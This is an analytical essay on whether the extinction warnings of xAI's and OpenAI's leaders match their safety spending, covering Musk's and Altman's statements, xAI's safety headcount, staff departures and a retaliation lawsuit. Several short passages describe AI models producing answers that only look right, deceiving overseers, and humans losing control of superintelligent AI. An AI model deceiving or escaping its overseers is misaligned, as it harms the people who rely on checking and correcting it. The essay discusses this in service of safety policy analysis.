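# Extinction warnings and safety investment at xAI and OpenAI

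## The two companies and the claim under test

OpenAI and xAI are American companies that build the large AI models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Grok. Leaders of both companies have publicly warned that AI could end humanity, and critics argue that both companies have spent little on preventing it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, puts the chance of annihilation at 10 to 20 percent, yet for most of 2025 the company reportedly had two or three people on its AI safety team. OpenAI warned in 2023 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. It pledged a fifth of its computing power to the problem, but then reportedly gave the team working on it far less and lost much of its safety staff.

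The two companies seem to contradict the natural assumption that people who think a disaster is likely will do more to prevent it. For AI companies, this assumption becomes the hypothesis of belief-driven allocation, which is that leaders who think catastrophe is more likely devote a larger share of their resources to safety. A company's safety investment includes the staff, money and compute it devotes to safety, and any delay it accepts before a release. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that trains, tests and runs AI models. The public can see a leader's belief only through the stated risk, the probability or description of catastrophe that the leader gives in public, which may not match what the leader privately thinks.

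If the hypothesis is true, a regulator or a prospective employee can treat a chief executive's worry as some protection in itself. Otherwise, they can infer very little from it about how the company will behave.

### OpenAI

Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the common good. It added a for-profit business in 2019 and recapitalised in 2025, changing who owns the business and on what terms. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) controls the business (now OpenAI Group PBC). A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit.

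Investors had pressed for the change. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt had the company not restructured. The restructuring gave the Foundation 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft 27 percent, while employees and other investors hold the rest. According to Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a special Class N share lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its entire stake. Gioino therefore confuses ownership with control in describing the nonprofit as giving up 74 percent of its control. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation had this $167 billion holding at the end of 2025 but made only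 about $41 million in grants during the year, so the holding should not be treated as a safety budget.

The restructuring also changed the wording of OpenAI's mission. Its tax filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely", which Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University quoted by Gioino, takes as a sign that profit now ranks above safety. OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal. The deletion seems to me weak evidence of a change in priorities, because the word first appeared in the 2022 filing (though earlier versions mentioned "safe" AI) and a company can add or delete it without reassigning any engineers. Ebrahim also makes a narrower point that seems to me to avoid this weakness, which is that outsiders will find it harder to hold the boards accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it.

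Musk sued to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership and undo its for-profit conversion, but in May 2026 a judge dismissed the case after a jury found that Musk had filed too late. A month later OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, puts the company's valuation at $852 billion and notes that it was still losing money.

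### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023. In March 2025 it acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) puts the combined value of the two companies at $1.25 trillion. SpaceX went public in June 2026.

The company also changed its name to SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October Musk agreed on X to rename it again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump had urged people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Reuters found no timetable for this change (*Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). The old name, xAI, is the least confusing because the disputed staffing figures come from 2025.

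Musk has an unusual degree of control over xAI, even for a founder. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives his expected share of the votes after the sale as about 82.4 percent. It also describes SpaceX, xAI and X as having been under common control before the mergers. So if Musk's fears did not affect xAI's budget, a reluctant board would be a weak excuse. Altman's position is different because any large shift of resources at OpenAI has to be acceptable to both its nonprofit board and the investors whose money pays for the chips.

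The other fact is that SpaceX's accounts group its data centres, Grok and X in one "AI segment". A figure for safety spending across that segment could therefore combine spending on two very different jobs, testing Grok for dangerous abilities and removing abusive posts from X.

### What safety work consists of

Alignment researchers try to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, even when the system is more capable than the developers. In one common method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that would be rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Once a model produces work too long or too difficult for them to check, training may reward answers that only look right. Researchers are therefore looking for oversight methods that would still work in such cases, such as having one model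 search for flaws in another's work or examining a model's internal activity for signs of deception.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. Testers choose a harm, break it into the steps an attacker would need, give the model tasks that resemble those steps, and compare the model's results with those of novices or experts. Ideally they test a version with its refusals removed, because refusals can hide an ability that a determined user would find. The results help prevent harm only if the company has decided how it will respond to a bad score, such as by adding protections or holding the model back.

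Safeguards against misuse include training models to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Content moderation uses many of the same tools, but its purpose is to keep hate speech, sexual abuse and similar material out of a product.

How relevant each of these is to extinction depends on how extinction would come about. Alignment research most directly addresses the risk of an AI system acting against people on its own initiative. Misuse safeguards matter more for the risk of a person using AI to design a pathogen. Evaluations help with both by showing how close the danger is. Content moderation is relevant only indirectly, as some indication of how much control a developer has over its models.

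A company can be good at one of these and poor at another, partly because the pressures differ. When moderation fails, users see it within hours and governments demand a fix. Neglecting alignment research may cause no visible harm for years, since the research mostly guards against harm from models that nobody has built yet. A laboratory can also publish excellent alignment research and still sell a chatbot that harms a vulnerable user.

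This is a reason to be careful with the best-known scandals. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, recounts that Grok praised Hitler in the summer of 2025, and that late in the year it flooded X with sexual images of people who had not consented, some allegedly of children. xAI says it has since blocked such images, after some initial delays. These failures were grave, but they were mostly failures of moderation and don't measure how much alignment research xAI does. The Hitler episode was arguably also a small alignment failure, since presumably nobody at xAI wanted it. The same caution applies to the lawsuits against OpenAI that allege negligence and wrongful death.

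xAI's whole safety record matters to investors, who can lose money through any kind of safety failure. According to an account published by Encode, an AI policy group, two former OpenAI employees and several AI safety nonprofits wrote a letter warning prospective SpaceX investors of "unpriced risks" at xAI. But judging whether xAI acts as though a 10 to 20 percent chance of annihilation were real requires a narrower count that excludes ordinary content moderation.

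### Three strengths of the hypothesis

Belief-driven allocation can mean at least three things, and evidence that refutes one may barely weaken another. Here, p is the probability that a leader assigns to AI catastrophe, and s is the share of the company's resources that goes to safety.

If the hypothesis is a rule without exceptions, then whenever p is higher at company A than at company B, s is higher at A too. One pair of companies in which s is not higher at A would refute it. A company with a frightened leader and a tiny safety team becomes a counterexample only when somebody finds another company whose leader worries less but which devotes a larger share to safety. People who cite xAI alone, or OpenAI alone, probably have a slightly different rule in mind, namely that any leader who puts p above some level will spend at least some decent minimum on safety. One company is enough to refute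 that rule, but somebody then has to defend the choice of minimum.

The weaker reading is that companies with higher p tend to have higher s. This allows for many exceptions. Suppose p and s follow the standard two-variable bell curve with a correlation of r. If two companies are picked at random, the chance that the one with higher p also has higher s is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. If r is 0.5, a fairly strong correlation by the standards of social science, that chance is two thirds, so one pair in three would be in the opposite order. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so any estimate of r would be very rough.

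The causal claim is that if the leader of a given company came to think catastrophe more likely and nothing else changed, s would rise. This can be false even where the tendency holds. Worried researchers may prefer to work for worried leaders and bring safety projects with them, which would produce a correlation even if leaders' beliefs had no effect on spending. The claim can also be true where no tendency is visible, if competition or a shortage of capital limits safety spending most at the companies with the most worried leaders. Such a company may spend little on safety but would have spent even less under a calmer leader. To test the claim, one would compare s at one company before and after its leader's estimate changed, and rule out the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

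OpenAI and xAI are attractive cases for testing the claim because they are unusually concrete. Musk has put a number on the risk of extinction and has the votes at xAI to act on it. OpenAI promised a specific share of its compute to safety, so outsiders can check whether it kept its promise. The two cases are not independent, however, because Musk helped found both companies and they compete in the same market. Whatever held down safety investment at one may well have done so at the other.

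### The order of judgement

Reaching a verdict on the two companies takes several steps, and their order matters because a mistake in an early one carries through to the end. Most arguments skip some of these steps, going straight from a quotation to a headcount to a verdict.

1. Date the statement. A warning and a staffing figure belong together only if they describe the same period. This is a live problem with xAI, where half of the twelve founders had left by February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* quotes Musk's remark that March that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". A count from 2025 may describe a team that no longer exists.

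2. Count the resources. Dedicated safety staff, meaning people whose main job is safety work and who belong to a team formed for it, are the easiest to find. Compute, money and accepted delay belong in the count too. Since the hypothesis concerns shares, the total has to be set against the size of the company.

3. Look for hidden work. Some safety work is embedded, which means that people in research or product teams do it alongside other goals. Jimmy Ba, one of the founders who left xAI in February 2026, led both research and safety there, and it isn't obvious how much of such a person a count should include.

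4. Choose a yardstick. One can compare a company with its rivals, with its own promises, or with what a person who believed the stated odds would spend. The same budget might look ordinary on the first of these and indefensible on the last.

5. Test explanations. A leader may not believe the warning, or may believe it and doubt the tractability of the problem, that is, how much an extra unit of safety investment would lower the risk. Competitors and investors may also leave less room than outsiders suppose.

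6. Draw the inference, separately for the rule, the tendency and the causal claim. A large gap between words and spending at one company could be enough to refute a rule about minimum spending, while showing almost nothing about what that company would have spent under a leader who was less afraid.

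## What the leaders have said about extinction

Musk has estimated the risk numerically several times since 2024. Altman appears never to have done so, although he warned about human extinction before OpenAI was founded. The table lists the main statements by the two men and OpenAI in chronological order.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Likelihood given | Outcome described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman, personal blog | None | Threat to "the continued existence of humanity" |
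| June 2015 | Altman, Airbnb conference | "Probably most likely" | "The end of the world" |
| May 2023 | Altman, joint statement | None | Extinction |
| July 2023 | OpenAI, Superalignment announcement | None | Disempowerment or extinction |
| Early 2024 | Musk, agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20 percent | End of humanity |
| October 2024 | Musk, investment conference in Riyadh | 10 to 20 percent | AI "goes bad" |
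| Early 2025 | Musk, Joe Rogan's podcast | 20 percent | "Annihilation" |
| June 2025 | Altman, "The Gentle Singularity" | None | Mostly benefits, with alignment still unsolved |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, policy note | None | "Potentially catastrophic" risks |
| February 2026 | Musk, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | None | People not in control of far superior AI |
| July 2026 | Musk, interview with The Economist | "Not zero" | Unspecified harm from AI and robots |
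| November 2026 | Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, essay | None | Loss of human control |

### Musk's estimates

In early 2024, Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 to 20 percent, saying that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer and Nobel laureate. That October, at the Future Investment Initiative conference in Riyadh, he said that AI was "most likely going to be great" but that there was perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance that it "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, 2024). Proto Thema (2024) treats the remark as a repeat of his earlier warnings about AI wiping out humanity, and he did call AI an existential threat at the same event. However, "goes bad" could also cover outcomes that most people would survive.

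On Joe Rogan's podcast in early 2025, Musk put the chance of "annihilation" at 20 percent. This is his clearest statement because it gives a single number for a specific outcome, and it dates from the same year as the disputed staffing figures for xAI. The familiar "10 to 20 percent chance of annihilation" combines the range from 2024 with the wording from 2025.

Musk probably did not repeat the 10 to 20 percent figure to The Economist in July 2026, although some accounts say he did. According to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), the interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, brought up the figure and asked whether he had changed his view. Musk replied that there was still some risk and that "it's not zero". When she asked again whether he still believed the figure, he talked about the heat death of the universe. He neither confirmed the number nor withdrew it. Francis Fong, a technology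 commentator in Hong Kong, nevertheless presented it as Musk's own assessment in the interview. A summary published above the transcript also credits Musk with the figure, and links it to the moment when Minton Beddoes asked her question.

His tone has changed more clearly than his estimate. In the same interview he said that he had decided to "look on the bright side", because he saw no way to stop AI. He added that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", since the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. This is consistent with his old numbers, because an outcome with a 20 percent chance is not the most likely one. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that AI can move him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, and points out that the optimism suits his business interests.

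### OpenAI's warnings

Altman was running Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, when he wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* in 2015. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. His ranking therefore depended on how much of humanity each threat could destroy, and doesn't imply that he thought extinction was likely.

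In June 2015, Sam Altman told a conference audience that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) also records him saying that if he were president he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to AI safety research. The remark about the end of the world reads more like a joke than a forecast, though taken literally "most likely" means a chance above 50 percent, which would make it the closest Altman has come to giving a number. The line has since gone viral without its context, as Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* explains, so a remark made before OpenAI existed can look like an admission by its chief executive.

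In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) notes that it set no specific goals, whereas a letter that Musk and more than 1,000 others had signed in March called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. A chief executive could sign the May sentence without accepting any obligation about his own budget. (The March letter did contain a demand, but Musk founded xAI in the same year.)

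OpenAI went further in July 2023, when it announced Superalignment, its team for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It warned that AI could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". This was the only warning in the table that came with a promise of resources, a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

Altman sounded calmer over the next two years. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2024, Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him whether he had faith that the government or somebody else would work out how to avoid the worst. According to Windows Central, Altman replied, "I have faith that researchers will figure out" how to avoid it. In a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that "we'll all get better stuff". Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker note that he still called alignment unsolved, but compared the problem to the algorithms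 that keep people scrolling on social media.

In July 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said on the comedian Theo Von's podcast that he expected people to remain the "main characters" (covered in Fortune's *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*). In October he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*).

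OpenAI's corporate language was graver by November. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that "we treat the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic", and that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them. It also predicts that daily life will still feel surprisingly constant, and asks for minimal extra regulation of most AI at its current level. These positions are consistent if the danger lies entirely in future systems, but both critics and defenders of OpenAI can find support in the note.

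In 2026 the emphasis moved to who holds power. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) opens with the choice between a future in which a small group holds power and one in which many people do. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, which would loosen as safeguards improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

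Even this essay is uncertain evidence of what Altman believes. Twelve days before it was published, he told the New York Times that he and Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed over the risks and the necessary precautions, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). The essay states a position both could sign, and either man's private estimate of the risk may be higher or lower than it suggests.

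Altman has avoided giving a probability of extinction when interviewers have asked for one. Around the launch of GPT-4o in 2024, an interviewer asked him for the odds of AI eliminating all human life. He objected to asking people to rate their doomsday predictions from one to 100, as Cordeiro recounts in *Sam Altman talks P-Doom, AI Girlfriends and the Future Vision*. In an October 2025 interview, he called the chance big enough to take seriously, again without giving a percentage. Without a number from him, nobody can tell whether he is more or less worried than Musk, so comparing the two men can't test whether belief-driven allocation holds without exception.

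### What the numbers leave out

Altman's objection to such ratings is partly right. Musk's figures have no end date, and their urgency depends heavily on it. If the danger is the same every year, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe is about 2.2 percent a year over ten years, but only about 0.2 percent a year over a century. Someone who believed the higher annual figure would have reason to change this year's budget, though at the lower one they might reasonably wait for better methods. Minton Beddoes added a ten-year horizon when she asked Musk whether he would board one of his rockets at those odds.

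In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4 percent and the median was 5 percent. Musk's range includes the mean but is at least twice the median. He is therefore more worried than a typical researcher if he has a comparable event and period in mind, but his public statements don't establish that he does.

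The choice of event can change an estimate as much as the choice of period. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Musk's "p(doom)", the usual slang for such estimates, as around 20 percent, and notes that some people use "doom" for literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about 20 percent for human extinction from powerful AI, and about 50 percent for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building it. "Not zero" is less precise still, since it covers both a one-in-five chance and a one-in-a-million chance, and this may explain its popularity. An executive at Google DeepMind used the same phrase in August 2026 and was cautious about giving an exact percentage, according to Fortune (2026).

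People also borrow numbers from each other. Hinton explained in June 2024 that his own impression was above 50 percent, and that he lowered it to 10 to 20 percent to account for other people's opinions. When Musk agreed with Hinton, he was therefore agreeing with something close to an average of views in the field. His agreement may have added almost no new information, even though two famous men naming the same range sounds like two assessments of the evidence. It is also unclear what Musk would have said if Hinton had led with the higher figure.

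At the Riyadh conference, Musk was speaking to investors while xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion. Saying that AI would probably be great was good for business. Admitting a 10 to 20 percent risk may have been candid and against his own interest, though it also advertised how powerful the technology would be.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher on Altman in *OpenAI #16*, arguing that he stressed the dangers when this was useful and played them down once it no longer was. Early recruits joined OpenAI partly because they thought it was an especially noble place to work. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, told The New Yorker that the project was "a pretty effective retention tool". Mowshowitz allows that Altman may have stayed candid longer than was good for the business, but suspects that even this candour helped keep staff.

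The essay of November 2026 does not easily fit this account, because alarm about superintelligence does not obviously help a company preparing to sell shares. It could still serve OpenAI's interests, since shared limits would also restrain its competitors, and OpenAI does argue that cautious developers will fall behind without common rules. Rivalry may also have affected the timing. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that the essay came out hours after Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a long one on slowing AI development. If self-interest can explain both the milder statements and the graver ones, a change in tone in either direction is poor evidence of a change in belief.

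### Expecting a catastrophe and wanting to prevent it

Even a precise and sincere probability of extinction would leave out much of what determines spending on safety. Suppose the risk is p₀ without a particular safety programme and p₁ with it, and L is how bad the leader thinks extinction would be. The expected benefit of the programme is (p₀ − p₁) × L. A listener can't tell from a public estimate such as 20 percent how far p₁ would be below p₀, and can infer L only if the leader shares the listener's idea of what would be lost. It is also unclear whether the estimate is p₀ or p₁, since people rarely say how much safety work they are assuming.

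In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that AI was the main risk Musk worried about, and Musk answered, "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about." He expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence within five or six years, and thought it foolish to assume that people could keep control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves. But he did not equate losing control with losing everything of value. He said that the spread of intelligence into the future would be a good thing, and that this would "ideally" include human intelligence and consciousness.

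In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz concludes that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive. Musk's own words can be read more charitably. He called himself "very pro-human" and said he wanted to make sure that people were at least "along for the ride". He was also speaking loosely, in a conversation that covered satellite factories on the Moon and the chance that he was living in a simulation, so it would be rash to infer a settled ethical theory from his remarks. But the interview does show that he can consider the end of human control almost certain without seeing it as the disaster to be prevented.

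Altman and Brockman have expectations similar to Musk's but favor a different policy. They wrote in their essay that even if developers align an AI system perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They conclude that developers should limit how far AI can surpass people. Musk concludes that developers should instead try to give AI good values, above all a commitment to the truth, and hope that it finds humanity interesting enough to keep.

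Musk sees some use in safety work. He told Patel that xAI was working on ways to look inside a model and trace where its reasoning had gone wrong or become deceptive, and he called this a solvable problem. Patel then asked what he was waiting to see before expanding that research a hundredfold. Musk began a sentence about "several hundred people", broke off to explain why he prefers the word "engineer" to "researcher", and returned to the tools he wanted to build. He did not say what level of danger would lead him to spend more.

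## Counting xAI's safety staff

The claim that xAI had two or three safety staff in 2025 depends on who counts as safety staff, the date of the count, the total it is compared with, and the source. With a team this small, each of these choices can change the answer severalfold.

The widest count would include xAI's "AI tutors", who label Grok's answers so that engineers can improve the model. That team had about 1,500 people in the summer of 2025, and some of their labels presumably taught Grok what to refuse. The narrowest count would include only people researching how to control AI systems more capable than today's, which at xAI might come to less than one full-time person. Intermediate counts could include the staff who stop users from getting round Grok's refusals, those who shape its personality, and managers like Jimmy Ba, who ran safety alongside research. Dedicated safety staff are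 the best starting point for testing belief-driven allocation, because a company creates such posts deliberately. But counting only them misses safety work done within other jobs, so the count is a minimum for the number of people who did any safety work.

It is also hard to know which source to trust. A company looks better if it reports a larger number, while former employees who left unhappy may remember a smaller one. Outside firms that estimate staff numbers have no such motive, but they can easily miscount a private company's staff.

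### Two counts for 2025

In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, surveyed AI developers about their safety practices. It asked companies to name their teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research", such as work on dangerous-capability evaluations, alignment evaluations or the inner workings of models. For each team, it asked for a description of the work and the approximate number of full-time-equivalent researchers and research engineers (two people working half-time count as one). It also asked companies to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research.

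xAI listed two teams. The first, which it called "AI Safety Engineer" (more like a job title than the name of a team), had three people. They did forward-looking research, but also worked on preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and on classifiers that detect harmful content. The second team, "Product Safety", had one person. xAI did not say how the first three divided their time, so the research most relevant to extinction may have had the equivalent of three people or far fewer.

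OpenAI said it had "multiple teams across safety research" but gave no number. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, called the matter confidential. The survey therefore can't show how far xAI was behind OpenAI, and it perversely makes xAI look worse than the other two companies for having answered the question.

The more famous figure comes from a February 2026 Washington Post article by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, which reported that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and several people familiar with Musk's thinking, and two of these people, both unnamed, gave the figure. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's detailed request for comment.

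These two counts agree closely. The Post's team is probably the three-person team in the survey, with the product safety employee counted separately. The agreement is reassuring because the company and its former employees had opposite reasons to distort the number. xAI was also frank elsewhere in the survey. When asked whether it had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) safe and controllable, it answered, "No, but we're working on it", which suggests it wasn't trying to impress the surveyors.

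The figure is well supported for the middle of 2025, but for the rest of the year it depends on two people's memories. The agreement between the two counts also doesn't show that nobody else at xAI worked on safety, since both may have used the same narrow definition. Siddiqui and colleagues themselves describe a small group of senior leaders, covering product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, who had other important responsibilities for preventing widespread harm.

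The Post is less precise about rivals, reporting that similar teams at OpenAI and other companies had "dozens" of people without giving a figure for any one company. If "dozens" means 24 to 99, a rival's team was between 8 and 50 times the size of xAI's. Even 8 times is a large gap, but a rival with 8 times as many employees as xAI could have had 8 times as many safety staff without assigning a larger share of its employees to safety.

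### The share of the company

xAI does not appear to have published its total staff for 2025, but a lower limit is easy to find. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, the company cut its data annotation team, where the AI tutors worked, from 1,500 people to about 1,000 in September 2025. The whole company must therefore have had more than 1,500 employees before the layoffs.

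The only source for a higher figure is weak. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at x ai?* gives 3,220 employees in 2025 and 3,814 in 2026. But it says the company began in 2014 and has its headquarters in New York, which fits an older start-up called x.ai that made scheduling software. Its figures also imply 18 percent growth, while its text gives 1.5 percent. It may have mixed up the two companies, so 3,220 is useful here only as a rough high estimate.

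No reliable count of xAI's technical staff for 2025 seems to be public, so the last two rows of the table use assumed totals.

| Total used | Basis | 2 safety staff | 3 safety staff | 4 safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 employees | Minimum before September 2025 | 0.13% | 0.20% | 0.27% |
| 3,220 employees | Estimate by Revelio Labs | 0.06% | 0.09% | 0.12% |
| 200 technical staff | Assumption | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
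| 1,000 technical staff | Assumption | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Dedicated safety staff therefore made up between 0.06 and 0.27 percent of all employees before the September layoffs, or between one in 1,600 and one in 375. This range is a little unfair to xAI because it employed its data-labelling tutors directly, while many AI developers use contractors who don't count towards their headcount. Dividing by technical staff makes more sense, since the survey counted only technical safety staff.

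The available evidence allows only a rough estimate of that share. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok left after SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. If they had been xAI's entire technical staff, four safety people would have made up at most 8 percent of it. The company kept building models after they left, so its technical staff was clearly larger, and the true share must have been well below 8 percent. Four people would be 1 percent of a technical staff of 400. A share of 1 or 2 percent is plausible, and so is one several times smaller.

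Staff are also a small part of an AI company's spending. SpaceX's *S-1/A* reports capital expenditure of $12.7 billion in 2025 for its AI segment, which includes X as well as xAI. If each of the four safety employees cost $5 million a year, which is a high estimate, together they would have cost $20 million, or about 0.16 percent of that sum. This calculation leaves out compute. Three researchers who can use thousands of chips may accomplish more than thirty who struggle to get them, and xAI has not said how much compute its safety team could use.

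### Departures

When xAI launched in 2023, it announced that Dan Hendrycks was advising it. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman had signed that May. Musk therefore had access to expert advice on catastrophic risk from the beginning. But an outside adviser does not build classifiers or run evaluations, and does not count as full-time staff.

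The team lost its leaders in December 2025. Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, names three people who announced on X that they were leaving:

- Vincent Stark, head of product safety
- Norman Mu, who led the safety team for post-training and reasoning (post-training is the stage in which a developer shapes how a trained model behaves)
- Alex Chen, who led post-training for Grok's personality and behaviour.

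Stark's and Mu's jobs correspond well to the two teams in the survey. If xAI had counted both men among its four dedicated safety staff and hired nobody in the meantime, their departures halved that staff. Chen's work shaping Grok's personality probably would not have met the survey's definition, because such work is usually product work, but Grok's praise of Hitler suggests that its personality does bear on safety.

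Their reasons for leaving are unclear. A source told Gold that around this time Musk held a meeting at which he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Gold does not report that any of the three gave this as a reason, though the timing suggests a connection. In his farewell post, Mu spoke warmly of the team and credited it with xAI's first risk management framework and first model cards (reports on a model's abilities and safeguards). The scandal over Grok's sexualised images broke a few weeks later.

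Ba left in February 2026. By Nolan's count, he, another co-founder and at least six other researchers left within a few weeks. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* links the founders' departures to safety in its headline. It cites two unnamed former employees who spoke to The Verge, and does not identify either as a founder. Ba thanked Musk and promised to stay close "as a friend of the team". Musk said some of the departures were part of a reorganisation to make the company faster.

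The two former employees made much harsher claims about the safety team. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) quotes one of them, who had left earlier that year, as saying, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." He said that xAI had let the safety team go and did little to review its models beyond basic filters, such as those for child sexual abuse material. The other, who left before the February reorganisation, said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Musk responded to the criticism by saying that everyone's job is safety (MEXC, *Everyone's job is safety*, 2026).

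"Zero safety" can't be literally true of 2025, when a few people at xAI worked on safety and published model cards. "Dead org" is more plausible for early 2026, since the people who had led the work were gone, but it is one person's description, and it is not clear whether he had worked on safety himself. His statement that xAI let the team go also seems to conflict with the December announcements, in which the leaders themselves said they were leaving. Companies sometimes let people they have dismissed announce their own departures, so the two accounts may both be accurate.

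Field adds that the organisation chart Musk posted on X had no safety team on it. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) lists the four areas of the new structure: Grok's chatbot and voice, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a project to have AI agents do the work of a software company. All four are product areas, and a safety team that sat inside one of them or served all of them might not appear on such a chart, so its absence is weak evidence that the team no longer existed. Musk told staff at the same meeting that "what matters is velocity and acceleration". The remark doesn't show how many safety staff remained, but it may have discouraged them from asking for a delay.

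### Devin Kim's lawsuit

On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading, the former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued both companies in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, sets out his allegations. Kim says he joined xAI in 2024, rose to a leadership position within months, and complained repeatedly that the company was neglecting safety. According to the complaint, this neglect "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law, in ways ranging from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. He alleges that Ba, his supervisor, fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to xAI's leaders on AI safety.

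xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) gives much the same account, but it draws on the same complaint and so does not corroborate it. In October a former xAI engineer, apparently Kim, told a New York City Council hearing about Grok's risks and his own dismissal, as reported by Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*. Testimony repeats a claim in a more formal setting, but it doesn't supply a second witness.

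Kim alleges that Musk expected xAI to carry out proper safety testing and that Ba flouted these instructions. If so, Musk's fear of AI did lead him to ask for safety work, and the failure happened one level below him. That would make xAI a less straightforward counterexample to the causal claim that a more worried leader spends more on safety. It would still count against the claim, because Musk controlled the company and could easily have found out that three people were doing the work.

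Kim's version seems to conflict with what other former employees say, but both could be true. Gold's source describes Musk as resisting guardrails, and Field's second source says he equated safety with censorship, but they were mostly talking about sexual images and rude answers. Musk could resent limits on those and still want to know whether Grok can help a terrorist. Kim also has a legal interest in his version, because it makes his own complaints look like an attempt to follow company policy.

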